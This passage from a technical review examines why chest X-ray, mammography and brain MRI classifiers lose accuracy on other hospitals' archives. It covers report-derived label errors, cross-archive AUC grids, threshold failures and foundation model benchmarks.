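For ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues combined two tools that find disease names in reports into one labelling program, which discarded negated and uncertain mentions. They had no hand-labelled NIH reports to check the results against, so they used 2,435 reports from Indiana. On these, 90% of the program's positive labels were right, and it found 91% of the findings it should have. But only 66% of its positive labels for pneumonia were right, and it found only 40% of the masses. The NIH reports are not public, so outside researchers cannot rerun the labelling with a better program.

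CheXpert's "uncertain" class preserves more information, but each research team must decide how to treat it. The choice greatly changes the apparent prevalence of both consolidation and pneumonia. For pneumonia, 2.4% of studies are positive and another 8.3% are uncertain. The best choice for training varies by finding. For atelectasis, Irvin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.858 when they trained with uncertain as positive and 0.811 with uncertain as negative. For consolidation, treating uncertain as negative did better, although that difference could be chance.

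Blank labels are a bigger group, and most researchers count them as negative. In MIMIC-CXR, the program found atelectasis explicitly ruled out in 0.4% of studies and not mentioned in about three quarters. Some of the patients whose reports didn't mention atelectasis probably had it, since the impression section of a report covers only what the radiologist thought most relevant.

Physicians labelled 27,593 of PadChest's reports sentence by sentence, and a neural network trained on these labels then labelled the other 82,338. When a radiologist listed several possible diagnoses, Bustos and colleagues counted all of them. They also distinguished between findings that a radiologist can establish from the image, such as a fracture, and diagnoses such as pneumonia, which depend on fever, blood tests and examination. Reports that state only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray are labelled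 "Unchanged", and researchers have to look up the earlier report or drop the label before training.

Labels that radiologists assign by reading the images avoid the problems of labels taken from report text, but the sets that have them are smaller. CheXpert's test set has 500 studies, each labelled by a majority vote of five radiologists. Other groups have had radiologists reread parts of ChestX-ray14. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) compared these new readings with the original labels and found F1 scores as low as 0.10, for pneumonia.

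### Audits by radiologists

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists marked each label "agree" or "disagree" and suggested a correction if they disagreed. They disagreed with 48% and 41% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, respectively, and with 51% and 50% of the CheXpert labels.

| Label | Agreement, MIMIC-CXR (first / second radiologist) | Agreement, CheXpert (first / second radiologist) |
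|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |
| "Lung cancer" | 15% / 30% | 30% / 40% |

This does not mean that half the labels in the archives are wrong, because the sample gave rare diseases as much weight as normal films. With 20 images per label, an observed agreement of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 64%. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. The researchers used the name "lung cancer" for a category that CheXpert calls "lung lesion", so the radiologists may have rejected some labels that were right under the original name.

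The researchers then compared the disputed labels with the reports. The text supported the radiologists' correction in 61 of 71 MIMIC-CXR cases (although the MIMIC-CXR categories add up to 74) and 64 of 70 CheXpert cases. They concluded that the program's misreadings were a major source of error. That is probably right for this sample, which consisted mostly of positive labels and so was well suited to finding false positives.

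A larger audit suggests that labels taken from reports would often disagree with the images even if a program read the reports perfectly. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label 650 Cambridge X-rays without the reports and, separately, the reports without the X-rays, with no program involved. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of the 794 findings that the radiologists saw on the images, 59% were negative according to the reports. Of the 618 findings in the reports, 40% were negative on the images.

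The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For consolidation, the two radiologists had a kappa of 0.94 when they both labelled reports, but the kappa between image labels and report labels was only about 0.22. The senior radiologist attributed many disagreements to missing clinical history. A white patch on the lung may be infection, fluid or blood, and a radiologist who knows the patient has a fever can use a more specific term. Pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without that history, had the best agreement between images and reports, at about 0.55.

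Fytas and colleagues also labelled 735 MIMIC-CXR studies, once from the impression section of each report and once from the fuller "findings" section. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was just 0.31. This affects the public labels because Johnson and colleagues used the impression for 83% of reports and the findings section for 12%.

In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), language models extracted labels from reports, and 17 radiologists checked them against the images, with three radiologists per study. In 619 of 1,000 studies, fewer than two of the three fully agreed with the labels. This figure is not comparable with Rafferty and Rajan's, because one doubtful label among several counted as disagreement, and the sample favoured patients with several findings. The 200 studies in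 the final benchmark all come from the other 381, so their images and reports match unusually well. This probably makes the benchmark easier than ordinary practice in at least this respect.

Newer language models make fewer errors when reading reports. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports in a public archive of chest CT scans. The new labels differed from the existing ones in 3.6% of cases, or about 16,000. Radiologists reviewed 97 of these differences and agreed with the GPT-5.4 label in 72. Relabelling of this kind corrects misreadings of the report, but not differences between the report and the image.

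### What counts as positive on a mammogram

Mammography archives use three main reference standards. In CBIS-DDSM and CMMD, a pathologist examined tissue from a biopsy and called it malignant or benign. In INbreast and VinDr-Mammo, the labels include a radiologist's suspicion score on the BI-RADS scale, where category 4 ("suspicious") covers chances of cancer from 2% to 95%. The Newfoundland labels similarly record whether radiologists found an examination suspicious. CSAW uses a cancer register, so researchers can count a woman as positive if she is diagnosed with cancer within a chosen period after the mammogram.

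Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues point out that biopsy-proven benign lesions also come from examinations that a radiologist first called abnormal. A woman with such a lesion would be labelled negative in CBIS-DDSM and positive in the Newfoundland archive. They still class VinDr-Mammo as "malignant–benign" in their own list of archives, although its labels are radiologists' assessments.

Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women, recall 500 for more tests, biopsy 150 of those and find 60 cancers. Another 20 women are diagnosed with cancer within two years. A model flags the 60 women with detected cancers and gives everyone else the same low score.

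| Reference standard | Positive | Negative | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's recall | 500 | 9,500 | 0.56 |
| Biopsy | 60 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Cancer within two years | 80 | 9,920 | 0.88 |

Tied scores count as half. The model and the women are the same in every row. A longer follow-up period would add more cancers, including some that were not visible or did not yet exist at the time of the mammogram.

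### Diagnoses in brain archives

Labels in brain archives come mainly from clinical assessment, because an MRI scan alone cannot establish that someone has Alzheimer's disease or autism. ADNI's first phase used the 1984 criteria for "probable" Alzheimer's, which are based on examination and memory tests, and accepted people with dementia only if it was fairly mild. OASIS-1 uses the Clinical Dementia Rating, which runs from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Of its 100 participants with dementia, 70 have a rating of 0.5, or "very mild". In ADNI, a person with that rating might be in the Alzheimer's group or in the group with mild cognitive impairment, which many studies leave out. OASIS-1 may therefore be a harder test for a network trained on ADNI, even if the scans are technically identical.

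The definitions have also changed over time. ADNI's second stage of recruitment added an "early" group with milder memory loss. New criteria in 2011 let doctors use biological markers as supporting evidence, and a 2018 research framework defined Alzheimer's by deposits of two proteins, amyloid and tau, regardless of symptoms. Under that framework, some people in ADNI's Alzheimer's group do not have the disease, and some of the volunteers labelled healthy do.

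Clinicians in the first ABIDE collection used an edition of the American diagnostic manual that separated autistic disorder from Asperger's syndrome, which the 2013 edition merged. Most ABIDE sites combined clinical judgement with a standard interview or observation test, but a few used only clinical judgement or only a test, and the sites set different limits on IQ. Differences between ABIDE sites can therefore come from how each site decided who counted as autistic.

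### Translating labels between archives

Before testing a model on a second archive, researchers have to decide which labels in the two archives correspond. Rafferty and Rajan reduced the labels of four chest X-ray archives to six categories, including PadChest's 193 findings and diagnoses. They merged "mass" and "nodule" from ChestX-ray14 into "lung cancer" and did the same with PadChest's equivalents, although many nodules are benign. They dropped "infiltration" as too vague, which is defensible, but "infiltration" was the most common of the eight diseases in Wang and colleagues' original set.

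Labels that seem to mean the same thing may cover different images. CheXpert's "no finding" label can include images with a pacemaker, because its rule considers only diseases, whereas PadChest's "normal" label excludes images with any other finding. Under the rule Wang and colleagues describe, a report could count as normal because it mentioned a heart of normal size.

Cohen and colleagues mapped 18 labels across archives and tested whether the matched labels meant the same thing. They trained one network with a separate output for each label in each archive, and added a penalty that pulled the outputs for the same label together. The outputs for cardiomegaly and effusion looked fairly similar across archives, but those for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening stayed apart despite the penalty. This suggests that these five labels mean different things in different archives,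 though differences between the images could also explain the result.

### When a drop in accuracy is a disagreement about labels

Label errors lower the measured AUC even if the model is as good as before. Suppose a share a of the images labelled positive are really negative, and a share b of those labelled negative are really positive. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to the model's scores, then:

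measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With a true AUC of 0.90, a of 40% and b of 5%, the measured AUC is 0.72. Real losses are usually smaller, because labelling errors tend to fall on borderline images that already have middling scores. Fytas and colleagues measured the effect directly by testing the same models on the same Cambridge images with both kinds of label. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 with image labels and 0.71 with report labels, and the model that ranked first with image labels came 13th with report labels. The measured AUC also depends on the labelling program. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* found notable differences between labels from CheXpert and from a newer program, CheXbert, on X-rays of American veterans.

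A change of labels can also hide a real drop in performance. If a hospital's radiologists label the external images directly, those labels may be easier for a network to match, which would offset some of the drop caused by a new scanner. An internal score can be too high because the training and test labels share the same systematic errors, so a network that reproduces those errors is marked correct.

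Cohen and colleagues argued that labels, more than images, explain why chest X-ray models transfer badly. Their main evidence was that models transferred well for cardiomegaly, oedema and effusion but not for other findings, which they would not expect if only the images had changed. But a new scanner could also produce this pattern by affecting the fainter findings most. Rafferty and Rajan's results also suggest that labels are not the whole explanation, since models trained on MIMIC-CXR did very badly on CheXpert even though the same program had labelled both.

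## Chest X-ray models tested on another hospital's archive

The most direct way to measure the effect of changing hospitals is to train a network on one archive and test it on the others. Researchers first match the disease labels across archives, then train the network and choose an operating threshold for each disease using only images from the first archive. They run the network on held-out images from every archive without adjusting the network or the thresholds. With four archives, each used for training in turn, this gives four internal tests and twelve external ones.

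A model's loss of performance at a new hospital can be measured against its own score on images from the original hospital or against the score of a model trained at the new one, and the two comparisons can disagree. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports an early example from Rhode Island Hospital, where a team trained networks to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. A network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH archive, had an AUC of 0.900 on NIH images and 0.924 on Rhode Island images, so it seemed to improve at the new hospital. But a network trained in Rhode Island scored 0.960 on the same images, 0.036 higher than the NIH network.

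Comparing with a local model is usually fairer because both models are tested on the same images, but the result also depends on the quality of the local training data. When a model is trained on each archive and tested on all of them, the two methods give the same average loss.

### Seven networks on four archives

In 2025, Rafferty and Rajan tested every pairing of training and test archive among ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, using their six harmonised labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and "lung cancer". They used only PA views and discarded some images from the common classes, leaving between about 14,000 images (CheXpert) and 36,000 (MIMIC-CXR) per archive. They trained seven well-known convolutional architectures on each archive. The table gives the range of AUCs across the seven networks, with each network's AUC averaged over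 the six labels.

| Trained on | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.72–0.90 |
| CheXpert | 0.48–0.61 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.48–0.74 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.49–0.86 |
| PadChest | 0.81–0.83 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.92–0.94 |

The average AUC was 0.88 on internal tests and 0.63 on external ones. Networks trained on PadChest had the best internal scores and still did fairly well on ChestX-ray14, but some of them scored barely above chance on CheXpert. Only networks trained on CheXpert did well on it.

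The thresholds transferred even worse. Rafferty and Rajan set each threshold to maximise the F1 score on validation images from the training archive. On the other archives, sensitivity was at least 0.85 in every test, but specificity was never above 0.44 and was often below 0.1. A ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 flagged practically every MIMIC-CXR image for every label, with a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 (the paper's text swaps the two numbers).

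The F1 scores confirm that the thresholds were of little use. Flagging every image for every label would produce an average F1 of about 0.26, given the label frequencies in the MIMIC-CXR sample. Of the 21 networks trained on other archives, 20 scored between 0.23 and 0.34 on that sample. The other has a reported F1 of 0.586 and a specificity of 0.003. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so one is probably a misprint.

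### Smaller losses on the same archives

Six years earlier, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, had run the same kind of grid on the same four archives. They trained only DenseNet-121 models, using both PA and AP frontal images. They counted uncertain labels as negative and averaged the AUC over eight labels.

| Trained on | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
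|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| PadChest | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

The average was 0.824 on internal tests and 0.760 on external ones. This drop of 0.064 is about a quarter of the drop in Rafferty and Rajan's grid.

On every archive, the network trained on that archive's own images had the highest average score. On PadChest, however, a network trained on another archive scored higher for six of the eight labels. One of these was pneumothorax, for which the CheXpert network scored 0.873 on PadChest and PadChest's own network scored 0.828. PadChest had only 163 training images with a pneumothorax, while CheXpert had more than 12,000. The difference in scores could be due to chance, because the test set had only 33 positive images, but a much larger training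 set could plausibly make up for a change of hospital.

Cohen and colleagues found that the loss in performance depended heavily on the disease. They report that cardiomegaly, oedema and effusion transferred best, with reasonable results for atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity. Results for pneumonia were poor whenever ChestX-ray14 was involved. They describe the infiltration results between PadChest and ChestX-ray14 as inverted, which presumably means AUCs below 0.5. They reset the thresholds on each test archive to rule out miscalibration as an explanation, so they did not test whether thresholds transfer.

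The researchers then trained a network on all the archives together, and it beat almost every network trained on a single archive. To find out why, they trained another version without images from the archive under test. They concluded that the pooled network's advantage came from having images from that archive in its training set, not from having learned to generalise better.

Pooch and colleagues suggest adjusting a network to each new hospital with a small set of local images. Cohen and colleagues advise against this because they think the network would mostly learn local labelling habits. Which advice is better depends on whether the images or the labels have changed, and neither paper's grid of results can show which.

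### Comparing the models with radiologists

An external score can also fall because the new images are harder to read. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, checked this by comparing models with radiologists on images from both hospitals. They tested eight models, which different groups had submitted to a public CheXpert competition, on 420 images from ChestX-ray14. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives into one score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect calls.

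| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average of five findings | 0.570 | 0.578 |
| Radiologists, average of five findings | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Models, cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.517 |
| Radiologists, cardiomegaly | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Models, consolidation | 0.336 | 0.551 |
| Radiologists, consolidation | 0.359 | 0.455 |

On the outside images, none of the eight models was significantly worse than the radiologists, and five were significantly better. Rajpurkar and colleagues contrast this result with the earlier pneumonia study of Mount Sinai and NIH data and suggest that larger and better archives may explain the improvement.

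For cardiomegaly, the models' score fell by 0.126 and the radiologists' score fell by 0.074. On these figures, harder images account for a little over half of the models' fall. Without the radiologists' scores, the whole fall would look like poor transfer. The estimate is rough because different radiologists read the two sets and the score also depends on how common the disease is.

### Why the results differ so much

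Three studies have trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on CheXpert, with very different results. The newest is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). Its figures below are for a DenseNet-121 across the eight findings that the two archives share.

| Study | CheXpert labels from | AUC on ChestX-ray14 | AUC on CheXpert |
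|---|---|---|---|
| Rafferty and Rajan | Reports | 0.87–0.92 | 0.48–0.54 |
| Pooch and colleagues | Reports | 0.834 | 0.682 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Radiologists reading the images | 0.857 | 0.824 |

The labels probably explain much of the difference between the lower two rows. Chapagai and colleagues tested on only 720 CheXpert images, but a panel of radiologists had labelled each one. The network also did well on VinDr-CXR, an archive of adult X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi with labels from five radiologists. Its AUC there was 0.893, compared with 0.829 on ChestX-ray14 for the same ten findings. Cleaner labels are a likely reason. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist who checked individual labels agreed with 86% of those from VinDr-CXR and 63% of those from ChestX-ray14.

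Pooch and colleagues also used labels from reports, so label quality cannot explain Rafferty and Rajan's scores near 0.5. Internal scores are about 0.05 higher in the 2025 grid than in the 2019 grid, and external scores are about 0.13 lower.

Undersampling may account for some of the higher internal scores. Rafferty and Rajan used one-sided selection, which removes images of the common classes that are redundant or close to another class. They applied it before splitting the data, so the test sets lost borderline images too. But they used the same filtered test sets for the external tests, so the filtering should have made those easier as well.

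Together with the restriction to PA views, it also made the training sets much smaller. CheXpert supplied about 11,000 training images, compared with about 134,000 in Pooch and colleagues' study. This could well have hurt transfer. It also left PadChest with 48 pneumothorax cases, about five of them in the test set, so one-sixth of PadChest's average AUC depends on a handful of patients.

Label mapping is unlikely to explain Rafferty and Rajan's low scores. It could matter for PadChest, but MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert need no mapping, and the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR still scored only 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert. The choice of findings does not explain the low scores either. Five of the six labels also appear in Pooch and colleagues' 2019 grid, where the network trained on MIMIC-CXR averaged 0.79 on CheXpert for those five. The sixth, pleural effusion, was one of the findings that transferred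 best in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

A random seed sets a network's starting state and the order of its training images. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, all with the same seed, but the result of a single run on external images can be far from typical. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained each network with three seeds. For a fully retrained DenseNet-121, the standard deviation of the AUC between seeds was 0.005 on internal images and 0.079 on external ones.

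Chance variation between training runs could explain why one network trained on CheXpert scored 0.54 on PadChest and another scored 0.88. It also weakens Rafferty and Rajan's conclusion that the choice of network matters less than the pair of archives, because with only one run per network, the effect of the design cannot be separated from luck. But all seven networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did badly on CheXpert, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

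The most likely remaining explanation is image preparation. Rafferty and Rajan do not report the image size or how they scaled the pixel values. Their network flags nearly every image for every label, assigning the same patient both five diseases and "no finding", which looks more like a technical mismatch than a response to different patients. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR both have flattened greys in their usual releases, and Pooch and colleagues found that the two had similar brightness distributions and that models transferred fairly well between them. If Rafferty and Rajan prepared the two archives differently, for example by converting one of them from the original DICOM files, they could have created a difference that does not exist between the standard files. This is only a guess, and testing it would require rerunning the experiment.

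For now, it makes sense to treat external scores near chance as the result of one study rather than the usual effect of changing hospitals. In the other tests on adult X-rays, the average loss was mostly between 0.02 and 0.08, although it was far larger for some diseases and some pairs of archives. *CARL-CXR* (2026) reports that earlier studies found losses of 0.05 to 0.15 between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, depending on the finding.

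### Thresholds fail in both directions

Rafferty and Rajan's thresholds produced too many alarms, whereas those in two newer studies with much better AUCs mostly missed disease. Chapagai and colleagues set the threshold for their DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, where it found 42% of oedema cases. At the same threshold, it found only 0.8% on CheXpert (one case in 121), and its sensitivity for cardiomegaly fell from 41% to 14%, even though its AUC on CheXpert was above 0.82 for both findings. They also trained a vision transformer, which found no oedema on CheXpert, but its sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 50% to 70%.

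*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a similar but milder problem in Thailand. Its chest X-ray model had an average AUC of 0.994 at the institution that developed it and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. At those hospitals, the model's AUC for atelectasis was 0.983, but it found only 67% of atelectasis cases at its original threshold.

A model trained elsewhere may raise too many false alarms for one disease and miss most cases of another, so a hospital cannot assume that the model will err mostly towards false alarms. The hospital can find out which errors to expect for each disease only by testing the model on its own images with reliable labels.

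### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on a very large collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. Other researchers then adapt it to a particular task, often by freezing its weights and training a small classifier on its output. Broad pretraining might make these models less sensitive to a change of hospital.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR to train classifiers for chest findings on the outputs of 18 public models, then tested these classifiers on other archives. They described each image by its similarity to 1,024 reference images, which reduces accuracy somewhat but allows the same classifier to be used with different models.

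| Tested on | Average change in AUC from MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|
| CheXpert | −0.077 |
| ChestX-ray14 | −0.040 |
| PadChest | −0.001 (not significant) |
| VinDr-CXR | +0.009 (not significant) |
| VinDr-PCXR (children) | −0.151 |

The losses on adult X-rays are similar to those of the ordinary networks in the 2019 grid. Some of these tests are also not fully external, because two of the 18 models, RAD-DINO and TorchXRayVision, were pretrained on images from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, according to their documentation. Such pretraining can give a foundation model an advantage on an archive even if the researchers who adapt it never use that archive.

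Choosing a foundation model may also involve a trade-off. In *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*, Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025) found that MedImageInsight was slightly more accurate on most tasks, while CXR-Foundation gave more stable results across the two archives.

The children's X-rays, also from Vietnam, caused the largest loss. In October 2026, Inácio and colleagues studied this case in detail by adapting six foundation models and two ordinary networks to adult images from VinDr-CXR and testing them on the same children's archive, which they call PediCXR. They reduced the labels to five (no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases). They adapted each model in three ways: training only a small classifier on frozen features, also retraining the last part of the network, or retraining all of it. The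 table includes six of the eight models.

| Model | Pretrained on | Adults, frozen | Children, frozen | Children, fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical figures and text | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.711 |
| DenseNet-121 | Everyday images | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.664 |
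| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.682 |

Every model's AUC fell by more than 0.10, regardless of how the researchers adapted it. RAD-DINO was the steadiest, with an AUC close to 0.8 on children under each adaptation method. DINOv2 has the same design and size but no X-ray-specific pretraining, and with frozen weights it did far worse on children. However, pretraining on chest X-rays did not guarantee good performance on children. BioViL-T was also pretrained on them, but with frozen weights its AUC on children was below chance, even though it scored higher than DenseNet-121 on adults.

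Retraining more of the network raised the mean AUC on children from 0.607 with frozen weights to 0.690 with full retraining. But MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP got worse, perhaps because retraining on adults overwrote some features that worked for children.

Age is an obvious explanation for the loss, since children differ from adults in anatomy and in the diseases they get. Inácio and colleagues cite an earlier pneumonia network whose AUC fell from 0.95 on adults to 0.82 on children. In the 18-model test, the classifiers from Boston performed no worse on Vietnamese adults, which also supports this explanation.

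But the children's images came from a different hospital and were labelled by different rules. In the adult training set, a disease counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Some diseases also had very few positive cases among the children, which makes the averages less reliable. Inácio and colleagues accept that their benchmark cannot separate the effect of age from the effects of the other differences between the archives.

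### Which shift caused the loss

Every test across archives measures the combined loss from shifts in population, prevalence, acquisition and annotation, without separating their effects. Between ChestX-ray14 and the CheXpert images that Chapagai and colleagues used, the median age rose from 48 to 62, the share of AP views (where the view was recorded) from 38% to 84%, and the share of images with oedema from 2% to 17%. The labels for the CheXpert images came from radiologists, while those for ChestX-ray14 came from reports.

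Such a test can still rule out some explanations. The network's sensitivity for oedema fell sharply at a fixed threshold, which a change in prevalence alone would not cause, so the images, the patients or the meaning of the label must also have changed.

Some shifts can raise a score while others lower it. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the competing models did better on external images from ChestX-ray14 than on internal ones from PadChest. The organisers had searched the NIH reports for likely cases, and radiologists had then confirmed the labels, so the external set was not a random or typical sample. Models were scored by average precision, which tends to rise when a disease is more common. The organisers warn against concluding that the change of hospital had become harmless.

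Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. For *CheXternal*, a physician used a smartphone to photograph CheXpert images on a computer screen. The patients and labels stayed the same, so any drop in performance had to come from the change in the images. The eight models' average Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.570 to 0.534, but the average AUC for each finding fell by no more than 0.013. Glare, odd angles and blur had little effect on how the models ranked patients, although a photograph of a screen is a poor substitute for an image from a different X-ray machine.

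*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) splits PadChest by make of scanner, training networks on images from one make and testing them on images from the other. Performance fell substantially in at least one direction, even though the hospital and its labelling rules were the same. The scanner split may also reflect differences between patients, because a hospital can use one machine for patients who walk in and another for those who are too ill to stand. A matching experiment trains on one sex and tests on the other.

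## Mammography and brain MRI models tested on another archive

Tests on mammograms and brain MRI scans follow the same plan as those on chest X-rays, but the archives differ from each other more than chest X-ray archives do. The differences are especially large in mammography, where some archives hold scanned film and others hold images captured digitally. Brain MRI archives are often small. Each scan is a stack of slices, so a careless split can put slices from the same person in both the training and test sets.

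### Film and digital mammograms

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) report some of the worst external results in mammography in *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification*. They tested three published models and three of their own, all trained on DDSM, the American archive of scanned film, or on a mixture that included it. The published models had reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.95 on validation images, and the researchers' own models scored 0.71 to 0.79. On three other collections (INbreast, MIAS and a private one from the University of Kentucky), the six models scored between 0.44 and 0.65. A switch from film to digital images cannot explain all of this drop, because MIAS is also scanned film and no model scored above 0.65 on it.

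Four years later, Velarde, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Networks for Mammography*, got more mixed results with four models whose developers had released the trained weights. New York University (NYU) developed three of them, GLAM, GMIC and DMV, on its own digital mammograms. A group at Mount Sinai developed the fourth, End2End, using the film images in CBIS-DDSM. A standard examination has four images, two of each breast, and DMV can score them one at a time or all together.

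| Model | Developers' own test | CBIS-DDSM (film) | INbreast (digital) | CMMD (digital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End2End | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GLAM | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GMIC | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DMV, one image at a time | not reported | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| DMV, four images together | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The NYU models performed close to chance on film, and End2End performed close to chance on CMMD, the Chinese digital set. DMV's 0.56 on film is based on only four cancers, because few CBIS-DDSM examinations have all four images, but the other NYU models did just as badly on film.

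With four images, DMV did slightly better on CMMD than in its developers' own test, but the task may have been easier. Every woman in CMMD has a benign or malignant lesion, but DMV needs images of both breasts, and the second breast is probably healthy in most cases. A healthy breast is easier to distinguish from a cancerous one than a breast with a benign lesion is. The researchers compared DMV with GMIC on 826 CMMD examinations, fewer than half of those in the archive.

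The test on OPTIMAM, the British archive, was much larger, with 11,440 examinations, and DMV had an AUC of 0.84. At a threshold that matched the specificity of the first radiologist to read each mammogram (93%), DMV found 54% of the cancers confirmed within three months, while the radiologists found 88%. This comparison favours the radiologists, since their suspicions helped decide who had a biopsy. When Velarde and colleagues also counted cancers found later, up to and including the next screening round three years on, DMV found 42% and the radiologists 64%.

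DMV's British score also depended on whether the researchers gave it heatmaps, extra images that mark where a lesion is likely to be. Another group ran DMV without heatmaps on a similar British sample and got an AUC of 0.77. Leaving out this one input therefore lowered the AUC about as much as moving to another hospital often does.

### The 2025 New York University system

NYU's newer system does far better on most of these archives. Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, trained a first version on 496,832 examinations and a second on 768,493. Radiologists had outlined cancers on 26,043 digital mammograms for the second version, compared with 3,795 for the first. Any improvement over the first version could therefore come from better labels as much as from more images.

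The full system also reads tomosynthesis, which reconstructs slices through the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The first version of the full system had an internal AUC of 0.945, and the second had 0.953. Most of the external archives have only ordinary mammograms, so the fair comparison is with the lower internal scores of the part of the system that reads those.

| Test set | Examinations | With cancer | GMIC (older model) | First version | Second version |
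|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, ordinary mammograms only | 19,684, then 45,504 | under 1% | not tested | 0.910 | 0.934 |
| OPTIMAM, Britain | 11,633 | 4,004 | 0.832 | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| CSAW-CC, Sweden | 23,395 | 524 | 0.943 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| EMBED, Atlanta | 9,998 | 121 | 0.782 | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| CMMD, China | 1,774 | 1,310 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| INbreast, Portugal | 31 | 15 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
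| CBIS-DDSM, scanned film | 188 | 92 | 0.610 | 0.827 | 0.791 |

Park and colleagues measure progress as the share of the remaining error that the new version removes:

error removed = (new AUC − old AUC) ÷ (1 − old AUC)

On EMBED, the AUC rose by 0.032, which is 29% of the 0.110 gap between the original AUC and a perfect score of 1. Across the large sets with a significant gain, this share ranged from 19% on OPTIMAM to 57% on tomosynthesis scans from Duke University, where the AUC rose from 0.944 to 0.976.

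The second version did no better than the first on CMMD, and its AUC on film fell from 0.827 to 0.791, though with 188 film examinations that drop could easily be chance. All of NYU's machines were digital, and training on more digital images may do little to improve a network's performance on film. Other changes can help, however. The first version's AUC on film was more than 0.2 higher than GMIC's, although NYU had trained both on digital images.

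The system scored higher in Britain and Sweden than at NYU, but it does not necessarily work better there. The Swedish test included only cancers detected by screening, leaving out those found between screening rounds, which are often harder to see. The Swedish images also all came from Hologic machines, a make well represented in the training data.

### Foundation models for mammography

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (July 2026), Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues tested whether features from 15 large pretrained networks carry over to new mammography archives. They kept the networks frozen and trained linear probes to predict the BI-RADS category from VinDr-Mammo, breast density from EMBED, and cancer from the Australian part of the RSNA set. They then tested the probes on 12 other public archives, using those with suitable labels for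 each task. The table gives average external AUCs for five of the networks.

| Network | Pretrained on | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms and radiologists' reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |
| MaMA | Mammograms and text generated from patient records | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
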